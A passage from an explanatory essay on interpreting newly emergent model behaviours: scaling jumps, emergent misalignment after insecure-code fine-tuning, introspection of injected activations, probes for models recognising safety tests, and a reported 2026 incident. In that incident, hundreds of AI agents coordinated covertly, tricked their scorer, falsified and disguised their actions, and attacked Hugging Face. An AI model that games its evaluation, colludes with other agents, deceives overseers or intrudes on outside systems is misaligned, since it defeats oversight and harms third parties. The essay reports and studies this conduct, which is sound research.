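Someone who has to monitor a model today would get less from a method that gives insight into a quarter of hand-picked prompts than from a probe that works on every prompt. But training a probe requires labelled examples, so someone must already know what to look for. The team that studied Haiku's poems had expected the model to improvise, so without a broader search they would have had little reason to train a probe for "rabbit" at the line break.

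## Behaviours that earlier models did not have

Researchers could say in advance what adding two numbers or choosing a rhyme requires. Newer models also do things that nobody had seen in earlier models, such as recognizing that a safety test is a test. How hard such a behaviour is to explain depends partly on whether it is entirely new or develops from something that smaller models already have.

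### All-or-nothing scores

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. The paper collected dozens of examples in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of sizes and then rose sharply. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored almost zero below 13 billion parameters, as did Google's LaMDA models below 68 billion. Even with 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 failed another test, in which a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the design or the training objective was to blame, but PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance without any major change of design.

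Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the choice of score creates most of these jumps. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the tokens are independent, it gets an answer of L tokens entirely right with probability

p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives

| Probability of getting one token right | Whole answer right | Expected number of wrong tokens | Loss per token |
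|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Scores on a test that accepts only perfect answers jump from near 0% to 60%, while the number of wrong tokens falls steadily. Short tests exaggerate the jump, because a model that gets 0.1% of answers right has about a 90% chance of failing all 100 questions on a test, which makes the ability look absent.

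Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of perfect answers, the jumps became smooth curves. When they still counted only perfect answers but asked many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also examined abilities that others had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% of these cases used either exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise.

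Wei and colleagues had already noticed that the loss on some tasks improved in small models whose scores were still at chance. They thought this explained only part of the effect, because many jumps occur in tasks that don't require a long answer. Some later results support them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored two sets of exam questions by the probability the model gave the right option, a measure with no threshold. Performance still began to rise only after the model's general loss had fallen below a certain value. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve without a minimum number of layers. The choice of score therefore explains many jumps, probably most of the early ones, but not all of them.

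### Training the same model again

Researchers usually train only one model of each size, and this hides another cause of jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers, using hundreds of different random starting points, and tested them on longer sums than any in the training data. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer sums and one that had not.

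Suppose that successful networks score 90% and the others 5%. If making the networks larger raises the share that succeed from 40% to 60%, the average score rises from 39% to 56%, but the most common score jumps from 5% to 90%. That jump is also the most likely result for someone who trains one network of each size. Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they replaced accuracy with a continuous score, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

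They found a similar split in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its last attention layer and output matrix to random values, 80 times for each training mixture, and continued training on news mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. With 5% exam questions, most runs scored near zero. With 10%, some still did, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 scored around that level or better. A larger model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached that level with only 10%. Much of this jump comes from learning to reply with one of the permitted letters, so a model that scores near zero may still know the answers.

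*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside a model when an ability appears. It uses Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. Each size from 14 million to 410 million parameters was trained from ten different starting points. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All models with at least 160 million parameters learned to do this, though at unpredictable times, and some smaller ones never did.

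The probability of the right number typically rose sharply between two successive saved copies. Baherwani and colleagues inserted the later copy's attention shares into the earlier one, for the 16 heads where this helped most. The earlier copy then did nearly as well as the later one, so evidently it had lacked little besides the right attention shares. The 16 heads included both parts of an induction head, one that attended to the previous token and another that copied. The result explains a sudden ability by a known mechanism, though only for one prompt at a time, and it doesn't explain how the query and key matrices came to produce these attention shares.

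An artificial task suggests why such learning can be abrupt. The model receives 16 random bits and must report, for each of 16 outputs, whether the sum of three particular bits is odd. Any two of the three bits give no information about the answer, so attending to two of the right positions doesn't help until the model also attends to the third. When Baherwani and colleagues added the correct pattern to the attention scores, the model learned the task smoothly and almost immediately.

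A sudden jump in ability is less of an obstacle to explaining the weights than it seems. If the jump is an artifact of how the ability is scored, smaller models already contain a weaker version of the mechanism. If the jump is real, researchers can compare copies of the model saved before and after it, or compare networks of the same size that did and did not learn the behaviour. But these comparisons need many training runs or saved copies, and outside researchers rarely have either for the largest models.

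### Misbehaviour that spreads from a narrow task

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small dataset, makes it easy to compare a model with its earlier version. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security holes. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models also became toxic in response to questions unrelated to code. This effect, called emergent misalignment, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It did not occur when the training code was secure, or when the insecure code had an educational purpose.

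In an open model, one can subtract the old weights from the new ones, and everything that fine-tuning added must be in the difference. Other researchers made this difference very small in 2025. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which examines how robust the effect is, uses their set-up on Qwen2.5-14B. All the original weights stay frozen, and training may only add a rank-one matrix:

W′ = W + 256·b·aᵀ

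For an input x, this adds 256·(a·x)·b to the output. If a·x is 0.01, for example, the addition is 2.56 times b. The column and the row together hold about 19,000 numbers, yet they can make a model with 14 billion parameters misbehave on unrelated subjects.

This is a much more precise answer than deletion experiments usually give, but it only locates the cause. The column b has its broad effect because of how the existing, frozen weights in later layers respond to it, so explaining the behaviour requires knowing what those weights use this direction for. ROME's edits had a similar limitation.

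If different kinds of bad training push the model in the same way, there may be one mechanism to find instead of many. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three models, each fine-tuned on one subject: medicine, finance or sports. The researchers asked each model 168 questions from outside its subject, eight times each, and counted the misaligned answers. They also took pairs of fixed answers to the same question, one misaligned and one aligned, and measured how fine-tuning had shifted the model's preference:

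ΔS = [ln p(misaligned) − ln p(aligned)] after fine-tuning − [the same difference] before

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | Average ΔS on 10 validation pairs | Pairs with a positive shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 26.8% | 0.290 | 9 of 10 |
| Finance | 34.5% | 0.296 | 9 of 10 |
| Sports | 27.3% | 0.290 | 9 of 10 |

The shifts are almost identical, as one would expect if all three kinds of training had strengthened the same mechanism. However, three separate mechanisms with similar effects could produce the same figures, and deciding between these possibilities requires comparing what happens inside the models. Ten pairs are also very few, and all the answers in them came from the medical model. An explanation would also have to cover why roughly 70% of answers were not misaligned, even though the same fine-tuned weights produced them.

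### Models that report on their own activations

Also in 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether a model can notice a change in its own activations. The experiment takes the average activation for a concept such as "bread", subtracts a neutral baseline, and adds the result v to the residual stream:

h ← h + α·v

where α sets the strength. The model then has to say whether it detects an "injected thought" and what the thought is about. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sometimes answered both questions correctly.

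Naming the concept is less surprising than detecting the change, because adding the direction for "bread" can directly raise the score of the word "bread". Detection is harder because the model must output "yes" when researchers have added something and "no" when they haven't. A model that always outputs "yes" would detect every injection but also report one in every control trial, where nothing was added.

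Lindsey's paper, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), gives reasons to separate detecting an injected vector from identifying it. Random vectors had to be larger than concept vectors before Opus 4.1 detected them, and it then did so in 9 of 100 trials. It detected the negatives of concept vectors about as well as the concept vectors themselves. For both random and negated vectors, the model named words with no recognizable pattern, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania". Lindsey suspects that the model made up these words, but that it may really have detected that something was there.

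*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) looked for the mechanism in open models, mainly Gemma3-27B. Before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, this model's answers reported an injection in 42% of control trials and about 40% of real ones, so they did not distinguish the two. After post-training, the model produced no false positives in the standard test and detected many of the real injections.

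OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published a copy after each stage of training, made it possible to find the stage responsible. The ability appeared with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses over the worse one. The researchers then repeated this stage with several changes, using 5,000 pairs of responses:

| Further training of the same OLMo model | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate |
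|---|---|
| Standard DPO | +14.4 points |
| DPO with shuffled preferences | +0.6 |
| DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 |
| Imitating the better responses only | −13.5 |

Training on pairs of responses from any single field gave the model some ability to detect injections, and leaving out any one field did not remove it. Nobody was teaching the model to examine its activations, so DPO probably connected mechanisms that the earlier model already had. This is an inference from the training results. The researchers also found that the base models lacked the finished circuit.

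The circuit was traced using transcoder features. Some later features, called gates, promote the answer "No" by default. Features in the layers soon after the injection, called evidence carriers, become more active as the injected vector gets stronger, and they suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these act on a common set of gates. Claude 3.5 Haiku's default features for being unable to answer work in a similar way.

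A simpler explanation would be that some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that makes the model say yes. For a single direction w, the effect of adding the difference between two concepts would be

w·(v₁ − v₂) = −w·(v₂ − v₁)

so only one of the two opposite changes could push the model past its threshold. Among 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, both changes triggered detection in 23.3% of cases. This requires a nonlinearity, much as the exclusive-or network with the neurons ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a) responds to a difference of either sign.

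How often a model reports an injection also depends on how readily it answers yes. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, the detection rate at a low injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3%. They state in the abstract that false alarms did not increase meaningfully, which understates a rise to about one control trial in fourteen. Still, the comparison suggests that post-training had taught the model to deny having internal states even when it had the information to report a change.

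This is one of the most detailed accounts of a behaviour first seen in recent models. But it covers a disturbance researchers create artificially, and doesn't show that a model's ordinary statements about itself are accurate. For example, when Haiku explained how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school, which it had not used.

### Telling a test from ordinary use

If a model recognizes a safety test, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence about how it will behave elsewhere. Researchers have mostly studied this with linear probes. They record activations on texts that come from tests and on texts that come from ordinary use, and subtract one average from the other:

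v = average for tests − average for ordinary use

After v is scaled to length 1, a new text's score is the inner product of v and the text's activations. The usual measure of performance, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen test text scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) built 480 such probes, one for each combination of 80 layers and six datasets, and compared them with simple rules based on features such as prompt length.

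The signal appears in many models, not only the newest. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found it in 35 open models. The best result, an AUROC of 0.86, came from a Llama model with only one billion parameters. The probes usually worked best slightly before the middle of the network. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that activations separate tests from ordinary use even before post-training, and more clearly after supervised fine-tuning. Models with a clearer separation also tended to mention more often that they might be in a test.

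It is less clear what the probes detect. If every test in the sample were a multiple-choice question and no ordinary conversation were, a probe that responds to the characters "(A)" would have a perfect AUROC, even if the model had no concept of a test. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) addresses this problem by controlling the format and genre of the prompts. The problem applies to comparisons such as the one in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, which tested its probes on 100 real conversations and 100 examples from a benchmark.

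Intervening on the direction should show whether the model uses it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* added the direction to the activations of one layer in three models, and the measured behaviour changed by at most 0.017 on the AUC scale. The paper concludes that an effective intervention must act on several layers. The probe may also have found a direction that the model computes but rarely uses. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests and then found a direction whose removal suppressed this behaviour. This kind of evidence could answer the question, but theirs comes from a model deliberately trained to have the behaviour.

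None of these probes explains how the weights produce the signal or how later layers use it. They are still useful for comparing models if the ordinary texts differ from the tests only in purpose.

### An investigation based on text

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The agents were supposed to be working separately on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they exploit security holes in software. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, investigated the incident. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared software repository. About 700 of these took part in the attack.

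Many of the agents had received tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. They worked together to trick the program that would score them, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how it worked. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the others. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in.

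METR's main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. None of this evidence contained weights or activations. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. METR could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

The text alone explained a good deal. Many of the agents tried to falsify the record of their actions because they expected the scorer to check how they had solved their tasks. Many also recognized that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. This kind of explanation is more useful for preventing a repetition than a list of active neurons would be, because developers can remove impossible tasks and isolate agents properly without knowing what any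 individual weight does.

But the agents' written reasoning may leave out part of what caused their actions. At least 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had deliberately disguised, although METR found only small-scale tests of this. It is also unclear from the text why these models were so ready to help one another. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain situations, but METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. Answering it would require comparing versions of the model or training it differently. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

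### How much of the difficulty comes from novelty

Researchers explained modular addition in a tiny network before they looked for similar mechanisms in language models. Behaviours that appear only in large models cannot be studied this way, but they are less common than one might expect. Probes find the signal for tests in a model with one billion parameters, and one with 14 billion can show emergent misalignment. For abilities that appear during post-training, a copy of the same model from before that stage can be more informative than a smaller model, as with OLMo and introspection. No small model is known to show the cooperation seen among OpenAI's agents. Larger models may also divide the work differently, for instance if Cammarata is right that their neurons respond to narrower categories.

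Closed weights are a serious obstacle, but often a temporary one. Researchers first observed the detection of injected vectors in Claude, and within months they were studying it in open models. Anyone can now download models as large as Kimi K3. But an open model that behaves like a closed one may use a different mechanism, just as clock and pizza networks compute the same sums by different methods. No open model can replace OpenAI's internal model as evidence about what happened in July.

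Most circuit methods also require someone to name the behaviour and collect examples of it. Before July 2026, few people would have assembled a dataset of agents that sacrifice their own score for the group. Even when a behaviour has a name, the examples may capture something else. A dataset meant to capture awareness of tests, for example, could do this if it compared chats with multiple-choice questions. The need for a name and good examples is probably the obstacle most specific to new behaviour, because researchers need some idea of what the model is doing before they can find better examples. J-space, which lists words that the model is disposed to produce, can suggest what to look for without a labelled dataset.

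The behaviour is also too long for a person to trace in full. Many of the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack contain millions of tokens, and each token would need its own attribution graph. At one hour per graph and 2,000 working hours a year, a person would need 500 years to graph a million tokens. Researchers would have to choose a few decisive moments, such as an agent's first reply to a request for help, but the reason for a decision might lie hundreds of thousands of tokens earlier.

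Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, might use existing mechanisms for new purposes. The labels researchers gave those mechanisms in an earlier model would still look right but would not cover the new function. There is little direct evidence of this in large models. The closest case is introspection, where preference training on ordinary responses produced an ability that nobody had trained for. Reuse could also make new behaviours easier to explain, since a researcher who recognizes the parts only has to find the new connections. For example, Pythia's sudden ability to repeat a sequence depended on two kinds of attention head that researchers had known about for years.

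AI agents can take over some of this work. They wrote and tested the neuron descriptions for Tigges and colleagues, and METR's investigators could not have read over a thousand transcripts in six days without their help. But METR found that its agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description. The first agent to analyse the transcript did not call this deceptive. A second agent, asked to check, said the first might have exaggerated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the plan. Such errors are easier to catch in work on weights, where researchers can test a claim about a neuron by ablating it or simulating its activations.
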